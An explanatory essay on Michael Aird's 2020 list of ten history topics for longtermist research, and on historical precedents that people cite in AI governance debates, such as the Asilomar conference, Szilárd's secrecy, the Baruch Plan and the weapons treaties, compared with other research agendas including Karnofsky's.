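# Michael Aird's 2020 list of history topics for longtermist research, and its bearing on AI governance

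## What did Michael Aird propose historians should study, and why?

Michael Aird posted the short essay *Some history topics it might be very valuable to investigate* on the Effective Altruism Forum on 8 July 2020, under the user name MichaelA. He names ten broad areas of history and, for most of them, says what decision or estimate the research could inform. Two of the ten, the regulation of technology and the spread of weapons, cover precedents that people now cite in arguments about AI governance, meaning the laws, standards, institutions and agreements that shape how people build and use AI.

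Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to do as much good as possible. To compare causes, they need estimates of how likely a disaster is, for example, or how long an improvement lasts. Many of them hold some version of longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. The usual reason is that if humanity survives, far more people may live in the future than are alive now.

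Longtermists pay special attention to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A war that killed half the world's population would be a global catastrophe, but it would be existential only if the survivors never recovered. A worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would count as existential even if it killed few people. Several of Aird's topics concern whether societies recover from catastrophes and how long tyrannies can last.

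### How the list arose

80,000 Hours advises people on careers with a large social impact. On 26 June 2020 it posted *Some promising career ideas beyond 80,000 Hours' priority paths*, compiled by asking six advisers what they thought the community undervalued. One of the ideas was to become a historian of large societal trends, inflection points, progress or collapse. 80,000 Hours reasoned that a better understanding of past turning points, such as the Industrial Revolution, might help people see what could cause the next one. Its main evidence of a gap in the literature was one case, in which Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now named Coefficient Giving, commissioned its own studies of the history of philanthropy because it could not find enough suitable existing work. In the same post, 80,000 Hours warned that academic jobs in history are scarce and that economics is a safer route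 into the same research. Its later career page, *Historian of large societal trends, inflection points, progress, or collapse*, keeps the recommendation and the warning, and still describes its investigation as shallow.

Aird replied to the 2020 post with a comment listing nine topics, taken from notes he had made after talking to someone interested in history at an EA conference. Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours asked him to turn the comment into a separate post. While writing it, he had a recent essay on malevolent leaders in mind, and he added a tenth topic on that subject. He left the number of topics out of the title because he suspected that numbered titles attract more attention than posts deserve. A year later, he remarked that he could have fitted roughly the same content under three topics or split it into twenty.

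Aird was then about six months into a research career. He had previously been a teacher and a stand-up comedian, according to the notes for a podcast interview on Podchaser. He went on to do research at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the Center on Long-Term Risk, and Rethink Priorities, where he worked on nuclear risk and then co-led a team on AI governance. He co-founded the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) and, according to its page *Michael Aird*, was its co-director until November 2023. He then worked at the RAND Corporation, where he became an associate director of its Center on AI, Security, and Technology, before moving to the grantmaking organisation Longview Philanthropy. Longview's page *Michael Aird* lists him as AI Program Director, in charge of its AI grants. Most of his career since the list has been in AI policy, and none of these posts was in history.

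### The ten topics

Career advice prompted Aird's list, but he did not address it only to historians. He thought other academics and people outside universities could also do the work. He assumed scholars had already written something on every topic, but he wanted more research, studies aimed at the decisions effective altruists face, and summaries for people who did not know the existing literature. This was partly because he thought the effective altruism movement's own analyses were mostly brief.

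His first topic is the history of all kinds of growth and progress, including economic, intellectual, technological, moral and political progress, as well as trends in violence. This research could help people forecast future progress, learn whether and how they can change its speed or direction, and judge how bad a civilisational collapse would be. Aird spells out his reasoning only for the last of these uses. If humanity is now enjoying several good trends, but historians find that such trends have been uncommon across times and societies and seem to depend on many conditions being just right, that would be a reason to regard the present trends as "fragile" and worth protecting from disruption. If such trends have instead appeared repeatedly in very different societies, survivors of a disaster could more reasonably expect them to return.

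Aird gives the argument in words, but simple arithmetic makes the role of history clearer. Let *p* be the probability of a global catastrophe that leaves survivors, *q* the probability that progress never resumes afterwards, and *V* the value of the future that would then be lost. The expected long-term loss is

*p* × *q* × *V*.

If the finding about fragility raised someone's estimate of *q* from 1 percent to 10 percent (both numbers are invented for illustration), the expected long-term loss would be ten times as large, even though the catastrophe would be no more likely or deadly. A longtermist who had concentrated on risks that could kill everyone would then have reason to spend more on preventing smaller disasters. The opposite finding would be a reason to shift money toward extinction risks.

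The most doubtful step is the inference from "rare in the past" to "unlikely to return". Survivors of a modern catastrophe might have libraries, machines and the knowledge that an industrial society is possible, all of which the people who first built one lacked. But they might not have the easily reached fuels that those people burned. In a 2021 interview that Aird quoted beneath his post, the intellectual historian Tom Moynihan raised the related problem that drawing inferences from past collapses is dangerous, because the civilisations that fell were mostly not part of a globalised technological world like today's. The historical record can therefore shift *q*, but probably by less than the simple version of the argument implies.

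Aird made a first attempt to answer the underlying question in a draft he pasted into the comments in August 2020. He saw strong evidence of positive trends in most important domains since the Industrial Revolution, but was less sure how widespread they had been before it. He also listed ways the developed world may have recently become worse, including animal suffering on factory farms, political polarisation and, perhaps mainly in the United States, incarceration. He said he had relied on intuition and what he already knew. Stefan Schubert, another forum member, pointed out that even firmly established positive trends would not settle how good the future will be, because it could be better than the present and still fall far short of what humanity might have achieved.

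The second topic, societal collapse and recovery, bears on *q* more directly. Researchers would study which collapsed societies recovered and how the process changed them. Aird wanted the results to inform estimates of existential and global catastrophic risk, as well as efforts to prevent collapse or make a good recovery more likely. The changes matter because a civilisation could regain its population and technology after a collapse and still end up with worse institutions or values than before.

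Aird's third topic was the growth, influence and collapse of social and intellectual movements. He hoped that earlier movements would show what might happen to effective altruism (EA) and its neighbours, including the communities concerned with animal advocacy and AI safety. A project that does good only if EA still exists in fifty years is worth less if such movements seldom last that long. The same evidence bears on what Aird calls the philanthropic discount rate, the rate at which a donor should treat money given later as worth less than money given now. If comparable movements tend to dissolve within a generation, there may be nobody left to spend donors' savings well, so donors should give sooner. People who know what broke up similar movements can also try to avoid it.

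The fourth and fifth topics matter most for AI governance, but Aird says the least about them. The fourth is the history of efforts to regulate technology or otherwise influence how it is developed and used. The fifth is the history of proliferation, the spread of nuclear and other weapons or technologies to new holders, and of efforts to stop it. Aird states no purpose for studying either. For regulation, he links to two works by an author he calls only "Grace" and to some sources on differential progress, the idea of advancing protective knowledge and technology ahead of the dangerous kind. For proliferation, he says only that it is related to the fourth topic.

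Readers have to infer the purpose from a general argument that Aird posted in the comments in April 2021. He wrote that knowing a subject's history often helps people predict what will happen in it, decide how to intervene (and which mistakes to avoid), and judge what to do about connected subjects. The argument is reasonable, but it applies to any subject, not just regulation and weapons, so it doesn't help anyone choose between, say, the history of drug approval and the history of aviation safety. Nor does Aird say there what finding would change anybody's mind about AI.

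Aird was more specific about the sixth topic, the history of predictions. He was most interested in long-range predictions, predictions of extinction, and millenarianism, the belief that a total transformation of the world is near. Knowing how often such people were right would help in judging how much to trust forecasts of existential risk today, and whether the present is the "hinge of history", an unusually influential time. Aird thought very little was known about this. In June 2021 he added a suggestion from the researcher Ben Garfinkel that someone study past fears that nanotechnology would cause an existential catastrophe, and draw lessons for people worried about AI. Any such tally needs careful handling, because the record of human extinction forecasts can contain only failures, since nobody would be left to record a success.

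Moral circle expansion, the seventh topic, is the widening of the set of beings whose interests people take into account. Aird thought that earlier expansions could guide future efforts to extend concern to nonhuman animals, future humans and digital minds. He also thought the topic was relevant to a major choice in longtermism, whether to work on preventing extinction or on making the future better if humanity survives. If moral circles tend to widen without much deliberate effort, a surviving humanity will probably treat other beings well, so the priority is to prevent extinction. But if each expansion depended on campaigns that could easily have failed, humanity might survive for a very long time while still excluding most of the beings it affects. Moynihan asked for research on much the same question in the 2021 interview. He said that individuals argued for very forward-looking moral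 positions long before those positions became wider causes, so something must have happened in between to create a critical mass.

The eighth topic is narrower and covers legal and political efforts to represent or benefit neglected populations, such as future generations, animals and slaves. Aird wanted to know how much priority such efforts deserve now and how best to carry them out. He thought the findings would also bear on the choice between preventing extinction and improving the future. He expected that Tyler John, who had reviewed the literature on longtermist institutions, and a British parliamentary group for future generations had done related work, but said he did not know the details.

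Aird's ninth topic was counterfactual history on what might have made totalitarian regimes such as Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union last a long time, and how long they could have lasted. He wanted to estimate the risk of lasting dystopia and find ways to reduce it. He suspected that historians had paid plenty of attention to why these regimes lasted but little to how long they might have lasted under other conditions, though he called this "purely a guess". How long they might have lasted is also harder to research, because documents can show why a regime survived a given crisis but contain no direct evidence about what would have happened under other conditions.

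The last topic is the harm done by people with high levels of traits such as sadism, psychopathy, narcissism and machiavellianism. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, an April 2020 essay by David Althaus and Tobias Baumann, prompted Aird to add the topic, and he referred readers to it for the reasons. He suggested studying whether Hitler, Stalin, Mao and Genghis Khan really had such traits, and whether the traits came before or after their rise to power. If the traits come first, there is a case for keeping such people out of office. But screening candidates would achieve little if power itself brings the traits out, and limits on power would be needed instead. Aird also wanted to know which institutions had succeeded in containing such people. This was the one topic of the ten that he said he might soon work on himself.

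### What Aird left out

Aird said he had almost no background in academic history and had written the post fairly quickly, and he asked readers to treat the list as a starting point. A few days later, in reply to a comment from Jamie Harris of the Sentience Institute, he said he had come up with the topics "off the top of my head", without going through any organisation's research agenda. The topics are in no order of priority. In 2021 he guessed that an ideal top ten would differ at least somewhat from his.

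He also said that his leaning towards longtermism had influenced which topics he thought of. For example, his list has no separate entry for the history of wellbeing, which 80,000 Hours had named among its examples. When a commenter proposed it, Aird at first treated it as part of the history of progress. He then explained that he would not be extremely excited about such a study, because human wellbeing so far is a small part of what matters once one counts animals and all future beings. A reader who rejects that premise would probably draw up a different list from the same materials.

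Within hours of publishing the list, Aird noticed that he had left out the history of the particular subjects effective altruists care about. His examples were concern for animal welfare, arguments about AI risk and AI safety, philanthropy, and the "randomista" movement, whose members use randomised trials to test measures against poverty. He noted this in a comment but did not add it to the list as an eleventh topic.

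AI is a minor topic in the post. Aird mentions the AI safety community as one of several movements whose future matters, and digital minds as possible objects of moral concern. He also praises the historical research of the organisation AI Impacts. He does not propose studying the past to learn how to govern AI. He also does not name the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, or the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists discussed the dangers of recombinant DNA. His nuclear entry covers the spread of weapons and efforts to prevent it, not how the existing nuclear powers limited their own arsenals.

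Aird's list refers to the Asilomar conference, if at all, through its two links to "Grace". They almost certainly lead to two case studies by Katja Grace that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, released in 2015. MIRI's *New report* (2015) from June introduces her study of the conference, and MIRI's *New report* (2015) from October introduces her study of the physicist Leó Szilárd and nuclear weapons. Aird included the Szilárd study in his *Collection of EA-associated historical case study research* (2021). When he made the list, though, he said that he had not properly read either linked work, but that both seemed relevant to regulation and proliferation.

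## What do Asilomar and the weapons treaties show about controlling a dangerous technology?

In *The Asilomar Conference*, Grace (2015) asked whether anyone had ever succeeded at a task like preparing for dangerous AI. Alexander Berger of the charity evaluator GiveWell had told her that such work looked unpromising to him because the danger was new and hard to reason about, and few eminent scientists were worried. He also thought that the remedies would be of little use if the danger was not real, that there would be few chances to learn from mistakes, and that the work had to start at least fifteen years ahead. Grace checked the Asilomar case against each of these features.

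### The moratorium and the conference

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In 1972 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford joined DNA from SV40, a virus that can cause cancer in animals, to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The laboratory planned to put the new molecule into *E. coli* next. Robert Pollack, a biologist who had heard about the plan from Berg's student Janet Mertz, called Berg to say how dangerous he thought it was. Berg was annoyed, but after talking to colleagues he put the experiment on hold.

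At a conference in June 1973, Herbert Boyer described a much easier way to join DNA from any two organisms. The work no longer needed rare skill, so restraint by one laboratory made little difference. The scientists present voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to examine the risks, and the Academy set up a committee under Berg. In July 1974 the committee called for a voluntary moratorium on certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new genes for toxins or for resistance to antibiotics. Many scientists disliked the request, but Grace found that everyone complied.

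The conference met in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, to decide whether and how the work could resume. The organisers doubted until the end that the participants would agree on anything. On the last night a law professor, Roger Dworkin, frightened much of the audience by explaining the legal liability that scientists and their institutions might face if the research harmed anyone. The next day the participants insisted on a vote, which the organisers had hoped to avoid, and backed the organisers' recommendations by a large majority. James Watson, Joshua Lederberg and Stanley Cohen voted against.

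The Asilomar participants agreed that researchers should plan containment into every experiment and match its strength to the estimated risk (Beeckman and Rüdelsheim, 2020, *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*). Containment could be physical, such as sealed cabinets, or biological, such as bacterial strains too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The participants also named some experiments that nobody should do yet.

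On 23 June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biological research, issued its *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* for the research it funded. The guidelines set out four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4. At P1, researchers could work on an open bench and pipette liquids by mouth, although NIH preferred that they did not pipette this way. At P4, they had to work in an isolated facility with airlocks and shower before leaving. NIH also required institutions to set up their own biosafety committees, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*.

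Companies did not have to follow the guidelines, but according to Grace they did so more rigorously than most universities, because they had strong incentives to comply and more money to spend on safety. NIH relaxed the rules as experiments continued without serious harm, and by 2015 they placed few constraints on recombinant DNA work. Hadshar (2023), in *Standards in biosafety & biosecurity*, treats the guidelines as an exception, because most standards in the field came after accidents, attacks or epidemics. She is about 70 percent confident that the guidelines prevented regulation.

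### Did it work, and would it work for AI?

The organisers got the pause, the meeting and the rules they wanted. Nobody knows whether those rules would have prevented a disaster, because recombinant DNA turned out to be fairly safe. Grace illustrates why that matters with a hypothetical in which dangerous organisms escape about once a month and better procedures halve the rate. If the organisms cause stomach aches, the procedures halve the harm. But if a single escape would destroy civilisation, the procedures only raise the expected wait for it from one month to two.

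There are also reasons to doubt that the scientists would have stopped if the danger had looked worse. Berg, Watson and co-organiser Maxine Singer all noticed that people thought their own experiments were safe but agreed that other people's might not be. Many participants wanted above all to keep outside regulators away, and some believed nobody should ever constrain science. The weakened *E. coli* also proved hardier than its designers had believed. The moratorium shows that scientists will delay a few kinds of experiment for several months, which is much less than giving up a line of research for good.

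Grace concluded that Asilomar resembled AI safety work in most of the ways Berger had listed, with two large exceptions. Eminent biologists led the Asilomar effort, whereas AI researchers seldom led work on AI risk. The biologists were also dealing with experiments they could already do rather than dangers fifteen years away. Both differences have shrunk since 2015. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, signed a public statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Developers now test models for dangerous abilities before releasing them.

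Asilomar strengthens the case for the analogy with AI because biologists noticed a possible danger in their own work, stopped before anyone was hurt, and wrote rules that people followed for decades. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* covers six such episodes and describes them as rare. Self-governance seems to have been more likely when the risk was easy to see, the government looked ready to step in, credentialed scientists and gatekeepers such as journals supported it, and the field was small.

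AI falls far short of the last condition, and the objections to the analogy are mostly about size and money. NIH paid for most of the research, so it could make its guidelines a condition of funding. AI companies raise their own money and compete for customers. The astronomer Martin Rees suspected that competition and commercial pressure would make a voluntary consensus harder to reach today, even in biology. The US Congress considered restricting the research in the late 1970s, and Berg believed that the prospect of commercial products ended interest in a ban. He advised publicly funded scientists to find common cause with the public before companies become involved, which is no longer possible in AI.

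The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, has also tried something close to the Asilomar approach with AI. It held an invitation-only conference at Asilomar in 2017 that produced a set of AI principles, and in March 2023 it published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. Thousands of people signed, but no leading developer announced a pause. The 1974 request had covered a few experiments and gone to a small group of researchers who mostly depended on public grants, whereas in 2023 the institute was asking companies to stop improving their main product.

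Tying oversight to public funding is a weakness in biology too. In March 2026 the biosafety professionals' association ABSA (2026) urged NIH to develop a framework for assessing biological risk in all projects, however they are funded. It also wanted biosafety policy to cover natural pathogens and toxins as well as recombinant DNA. According to the French campaign site Inf'OGM (2025), private money was rare in the field in 1975 but is now almost everywhere in it.

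More than 300 people returned to Asilomar in February 2025 for a fiftieth-anniversary meeting. *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (Cernea Clark, 2025) reports that historian Luis Campos, the meeting's lead organiser, described three competing accounts of the 1975 conference: it was a model of responsible self-government, it needlessly disrupted good science, or a self-serving elite used it to escape outside oversight. Grace's evidence supports part of each account, so anyone who cites Asilomar as a precedent for AI needs to say which part they mean.

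The 2025 meeting covered AI only where it meets biotechnology, for example in the design of organisms. Its main products were "entreaties", which are recommendations and calls for dialogue. Each needed endorsement from at least a tenth of those attending, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. In 1975, a funder was ready to turn the participants' recommendations into conditions for grants.

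### Did the biosafety levels come from Asilomar?

Laboratories around the world now classify themselves by biosafety level, from BSL-1 to BSL-4. While asking for studies of safety standards, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, mentioned that a language model had traced these levels to the Asilomar conference. He could find no source for the claim, and an expert he consulted was fairly sure it was false. A forum commenter, naevia, replied that the conference's summary statement recommends four levels of containment much like today's, and that the conference heavily influenced the NIH guidelines. But naevia could not confirm that the modern levels drew on the P1 to P4 levels in those guidelines, or that nobody had thought of four levels before 1975.

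Government documents show that the US Centers for Disease Control had sorted disease agents into four classes of hazard by 1974, before the conference. The Centers and NIH took the format of their 1984 laboratory safety manual from that classification, and they described BSL-1 to BSL-4 in terms that parallel P1 to P4. The language model and the expert were therefore both partly right, since the fourfold scheme is older than Asilomar but the conference did help to shape the modern levels.

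### Szilárd and the secrecy of fission

The physicist Leó Szilárd tried to control a technology by keeping other people from learning that it was possible. According to AI Impacts, in 1934 he patented the nuclear chain reaction, in which neutrons split atoms and release more neutrons that split more atoms, and by 1936 the British authorities had agreed to keep the patent secret. Katja Grace, who researched the case for AI Impacts, could not establish whether he meant the patent to hide the idea or to bring it to the military's attention. According to MIRI's summary of her findings, it did neither.

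By early 1939 physicists knew that uranium atoms could split, but not how many neutrons each split released. The reaction would grow if, on average, more than one of those neutrons split another atom. OSTI's *Leo Szilard* reports that in March two teams at Columbia University, one of them Szilárd's, found that about two neutrons emerged for each one absorbed, and that a team under Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris found the same. Szilárd had persuaded some colleagues to withhold sensitive results, but Joliot-Curie declined and published. Grace concluded that his paper led several powers to begin weapons programmes.

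Grace confirmed that Szilárd foresaw a dangerous technology but found much less evidence that he made the world safer, though he is often credited with both. His secrecy probably slowed the German project somewhat, but that project fell far behind the American one for unrelated reasons. He and Albert Einstein alerted President Roosevelt in 1939, and Roosevelt set up a committee on uranium, but it does not seem to have caused the American programme's later acceleration. MIRI noted that nobody had separately vetted these conclusions.

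Secrecy worked better once the war gave people a stronger reason for it. Glenn Seaborg's group at the University of California discovered plutonium in December 1940 and soon submitted its papers on the element to a journal. According to Bernstein's *Secrets*, the details stayed unpublished until after the war.

The episode is a useful warning for AI because one refusal was enough to undo everyone else's restraint. A developer that publishes a dangerous method, or releases a model for anyone to download, cannot take it back, and its rivals' caution becomes pointless. But the analogy is weak in one important respect, because governments learned from Joliot-Curie's number that a bomb might be worth trying to build, whereas governments today already know that AI matters. The secrets AI developers can still keep from one another are mostly know-how and the models themselves.

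### The Baruch Plan

After 1945 the United States had a monopoly on the atomic bomb that its advisers expected to be short. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces the attempts to replace that monopoly with international control. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, an American plan of March 1946, was based on the view that inspections alone would fail. Under the plan, a United Nations agency would own the world's uranium mines and every dangerous plant. The agency would spread the plants across countries so that no nation would be left with all of them if the scheme collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs and facilities in stages.

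Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations in June, made it harder for the Soviet Union to accept. He wanted to abolish the veto on atomic matters, demanded swift punishment for violators, and insisted on a survey of Soviet resources as the first step. The Soviet Union would have had to reveal its secrets at the start, while the United States could still withdraw having given up little. Days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that all atomic weapons be destroyed within three months of a treaty taking effect, with the veto intact. Only the United States had any, so each government was asking the other to take the first large risk.

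Ten countries voted for the plan in December 1946, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949. The combined American and Soviet stockpile grew from fewer than 20 warheads in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959.

Zaidi and Dafoe think any one of several causes would have been enough to defeat the plan. By the middle of 1946, both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. The most hopeful of the paper's nine lessons is that a proposal that would normally look naive can become official policy when a technology is frightening enough and international politics is unsettled, though some of its supporters will be cynical and some will leave. Scientists strongly influenced the early proposals, but opponents could dismiss the scientists as politically innocent. Officials mostly improvised, with poor information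 and domestic politics in mind. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that this is a single case and that one large shock might have changed the outcome, so they put more weight on how people made decisions than on the final failure.

People who want an AI treaty interpret the failure of the 1946 Baruch Plan differently. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* takes it as evidence that states resist giving up sovereignty even when everyone would benefit, and points to the later US-Soviet SALT agreements as proof that bitter rivals can still cooperate. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. That may be true, but the plan's failure is weak evidence for it, because if Zaidi and Dafoe are right that any one of several obstacles would have doomed the plan, a more modest one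 might have failed too.

The best reason for people working on AI governance to study the Baruch Plan is that influential people in the leading country seriously considered giving up their lead. Zaidi and Dafoe list many differences between the two cases, most of which make AI harder to control. Private companies build AI, the technology is already spread across the economy, and nobody has seen it do what the bomb did to Hiroshima. Outsiders can detect a nuclear test, but they have no comparable signal for a new model. The value of more bombs also levels off once a country can retaliate after any attack, whereas Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being worth having. A few differences make AI easier to control. They judged in 2021 that the great powers knew more about each other than in 1946 and had less directly opposed interests.

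### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Governments later settled for less in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. Five countries kept their nuclear weapons and promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The other members promised not to acquire any, accepted international inspections of their nuclear material, and got access to peaceful nuclear technology.

Nuclear weapons have spread less under the treaty than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have the bomb within about a decade, and today nine do. South Africa dismantled its weapons before joining. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. It is also hard to say how much of this restraint the treaty caused, because many countries that could have built weapons were under American protection.

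The promise to disarm has fared worse. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian long-range arsenals, expired in February 2026. Glaser (2025), in *How Scientists and Engineers Can Help Shape Technologies*, told American physicists that the number of nuclear weapons worldwide was rising for the first time since the end of the Cold War.

It is encouraging for AI governance that a dangerous technology can spread slowly for decades under an unequal and incomplete treaty, especially when inspectors can monitor a scarce ingredient. Enriched uranium and plutonium are hard to make, and the advanced chips used to train AI might be a similar ingredient. The comparison fails once a model is trained, because someone who steals the model can easily copy it, while a country that acquires a bomb's design still has to produce the material. Most countries could also give up nuclear weapons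 without giving up much trade, and few would say the same of advanced AI.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The organisers of Asilomar left germ warfare off the agenda because they felt they had no control over it. A month after the conference, the Biological Weapons Convention took effect. Its members promise not to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons. The convention fits Aird's fifth topic, although he does not name it there.

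The convention has no inspectors and no system for checking that members comply. The Soviet Union, one of the countries with which the treaty was deposited, secretly expanded its weapons programme after signing. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme only in 1992. Members then spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets. In 2022 members set up a working group to try again, but its December 2024 session ended without agreement. Hadshar lists some partial substitutes, including coordinated export controls and a 2004 UN resolution that requires states to pass their own laws against the spread of biological weapons.

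Bans on biological weapons are hard to inspect because the same equipment and microbes are used to make vaccines and weapons, so an inspector often has to judge what people intend. AI has the same problem, since one model can help to defend a computer network or to attack it. The Soviet case shows how long a government can cheat on a ban that nobody checks. AI could be easier to inspect in one respect, because training the most advanced models takes large data centres full of specialised chips, which inspectors could at least find and count, while a biological weapons programme can fit inside an ordinary-looking laboratory.

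## How does the list compare with Holden Karnofsky's and other research agendas?

Aird's list was one of several research agendas that people in or near the effective altruism movement published between 2018 and 2023. Aird started from history and asked what it could teach, while others, including Holden Karnofsky, started from decisions about AI and turned to history only where it seemed likely to help. The agenda most similar to Aird's appeared in the comments on the list.

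### Jamie Harris's nine topics

In 2020 Jamie Harris was a researcher at the Sentience Institute, which studied history mainly for lessons that could help the movement against animal farming. He replied to Aird with nine topics of his own. Several overlap with Aird's, including social movements, academic movements and failures of cooperation.

Harris also listed the history of new technologies and of efforts to regulate them, but for almost the opposite purpose to most AI governance work. The institute wanted cultured meat and plant-based substitutes to displace animal products, so it had studied the adoption of nuclear power, genetically modified foods and biofuels. The public opposition that held back genetically modified food is a warning to anyone promoting cultured meat, but it might encourage someone who wants to slow AI down. A researcher working from Aird's list could not tell which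 lesson to look for.

The most fundamental question Harris adds is whether people can change the course of history on purpose, since lessons from the past are of little use to people who cannot act on them. In 2019 he tried to judge how far major turning points depended on thoughtful people, on slow forces that nobody could easily influence, and on luck or snap decisions. He admitted that he had not done this very systematically, and suggested that a better study would start from a long list of turning points and pick a sample balanced by type and size.

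The philosopher William MacAskill had suggested a narrower design to him, finding people who knew what they wanted to change and checking whether they managed it. This would probably give a better estimate of the odds of success, because a list of turning points leaves out most of the people who tried to cause one and failed. Another philosopher, Christian Tarsney, thought people had a better chance of shaping the aftermath of a huge event, such as a world war, than of causing one.

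Harris wanted to know why some churches, royal houses, armies, banks and corporations have lasted for centuries when others have not. Aird had asked how long movements and dictatorships last, but not about institutions in general. Harris also proposed studying how values polarise, how hard past societies tried to prevent suffering on a large scale, and when formal research has and has not influenced critical decisions. The last topic would help in judging whether any of these agendas is worth carrying out.

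He thought social scientists would usually do this work better than historians. He wrote that any of the topics could take a month or several lifetimes, so researchers might need to cap the time they spend on each case.

### 80,000 Hours and Allan Dafoe

In *Research questions that could have a big social impact, organised by discipline*, 80,000 Hours turned Aird's fourth topic into a concrete task by asking researchers for case studies of successes and failures in the regulation and governance of technology. It offered Grace's work on Asilomar and Szilárd as examples of how to do this outside academic history. A researcher can start on that task straight away. Asking for failures is also an improvement, since someone who studies only successes cannot tell which features caused them.

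The same page has other historical questions that bear on AI. One, adapted from Nick Beckstead, is how many significant successes came from people who were explicitly working on a problem at least thirty years away. A good answer would help settle Alexander Berger's doubt about work that has to start fifteen years ahead. Another, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, is what has encouraged companies and countries to take risks and enter arms races. 80,000 Hours warned, though, that it often chose questions because they were good illustrations, even when others seemed more important.

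Harris had heard that the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had an agenda with many ideas for historical case studies, but he had not looked through it. Its director, the political scientist Allan Dafoe, had published *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* in 2018. In the questions that 80,000 Hours took from it, Dafoe starts from AI and doesn't specify which historical precedents to study. He asks what could set off an international AI race, how dangerous it would be, and whether norms, agreements or institutions could help countries avoid or escape it. The possible measures he lists include verification, enforcement and international control.

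The Baruch Plan is an obvious precedent for that question, and Dafoe later studied it with Waqar Zaidi. Dafoe also asks whether AI-enabled surveillance, persuasion and robotics could make totalitarian governments more capable and resilient. Research on Aird's ninth topic, how long the Nazi and Soviet regimes might have lasted, would partly answer this. Historians could show how much past dictators depended on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, but the historical record cannot settle how far machines could replace those people.

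### Karnofsky's questions for "the most important century"

Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy and later joined the AI developer Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He had argued in a series of essays that this could be the most important century in history because people may develop transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

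In February 2022 Karnofsky followed the series with *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century*, a list of eleven questions. Four concern alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Four concern strategy, such as what a company should do if it is close to building transformative AI but does not know whether the system would be safe. The other three concern takeoff, the speed at which AI goes from modest uses to transforming the world, and what it would mean for industries and investors. He estimated that fewer than twenty people worked full-time on questions like these at organisations with more than one person.

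For each question, Karnofsky explains which decisions an answer could change. If there were good arguments that alignment will be very hard, funders could fund efforts to spread those arguments and push companies and governments to coordinate. If there were good arguments that it won't be very hard, they could instead help the countries or companies most likely to use AI wisely to get ahead. Aird had reasoned similarly about civilisational collapse.

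Karnofsky names history as evidence only once in his appendix, *detailed discussion of important, actionable questions for the most important century*, when he discusses whether it matters which country develops transformative AI first. He suggests that one way to approach this question is to infer from history, current policy and culture how competent different governments are and how likely they are to understand and reduce catastrophic risks.

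For the other questions, Karnofsky mostly recommends inventing scenarios, exchanging arguments with critics, forecasting and economic modelling. Two of his colleagues at Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson and Joe Carlsmith, had led work on a rough spreadsheet that combined factors such as each country's chance of a decisive lead with the likely results. Karnofsky thought people would be right to mock the model if anyone relied on it in that form for a high-stakes decision.

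He could have made more use of the past. In one of his takeoff scenarios, annual world economic growth rises from a steady few percent to at least 100 percent within five to ten years. The world economy has never grown at anything close to that rate, but historians can estimate how long earlier technologies took to spread once they worked, and AI Impacts had already studied how often technologies cause sudden jumps in progress. The question of what a company should do when it does not know how close its rivals are also resembles one on which Szilárd and Joliot-Curie disagreed in 1939.

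In a 2021 series of essays on whether life has got better, Karnofsky concluded that it clearly had since the Industrial Revolution, but he was much less sure about the thousands of years before. Aird had reached a similar view in the draft he posted under his list. In 2022 Karnofsky looked at how well the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein had predicted the future, and judged that the record of past futurists was not bad enough to discredit long-range forecasting. These essays fall under Aird's first and sixth topics, although Karnofsky wrote them for his own argument about this century.

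### Paid case studies of safety standards

In May 2023 Karnofsky offered to pay for case studies of safety standards in other industries, which is the closest any of these agendas comes to Aird's fourth topic. The Center for a New American Security and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) had already held workshops in autumn 2022 that used case studies of earlier standards to draw lessons for AI, according to CSET's *Repurposing the Wheel* (2023).

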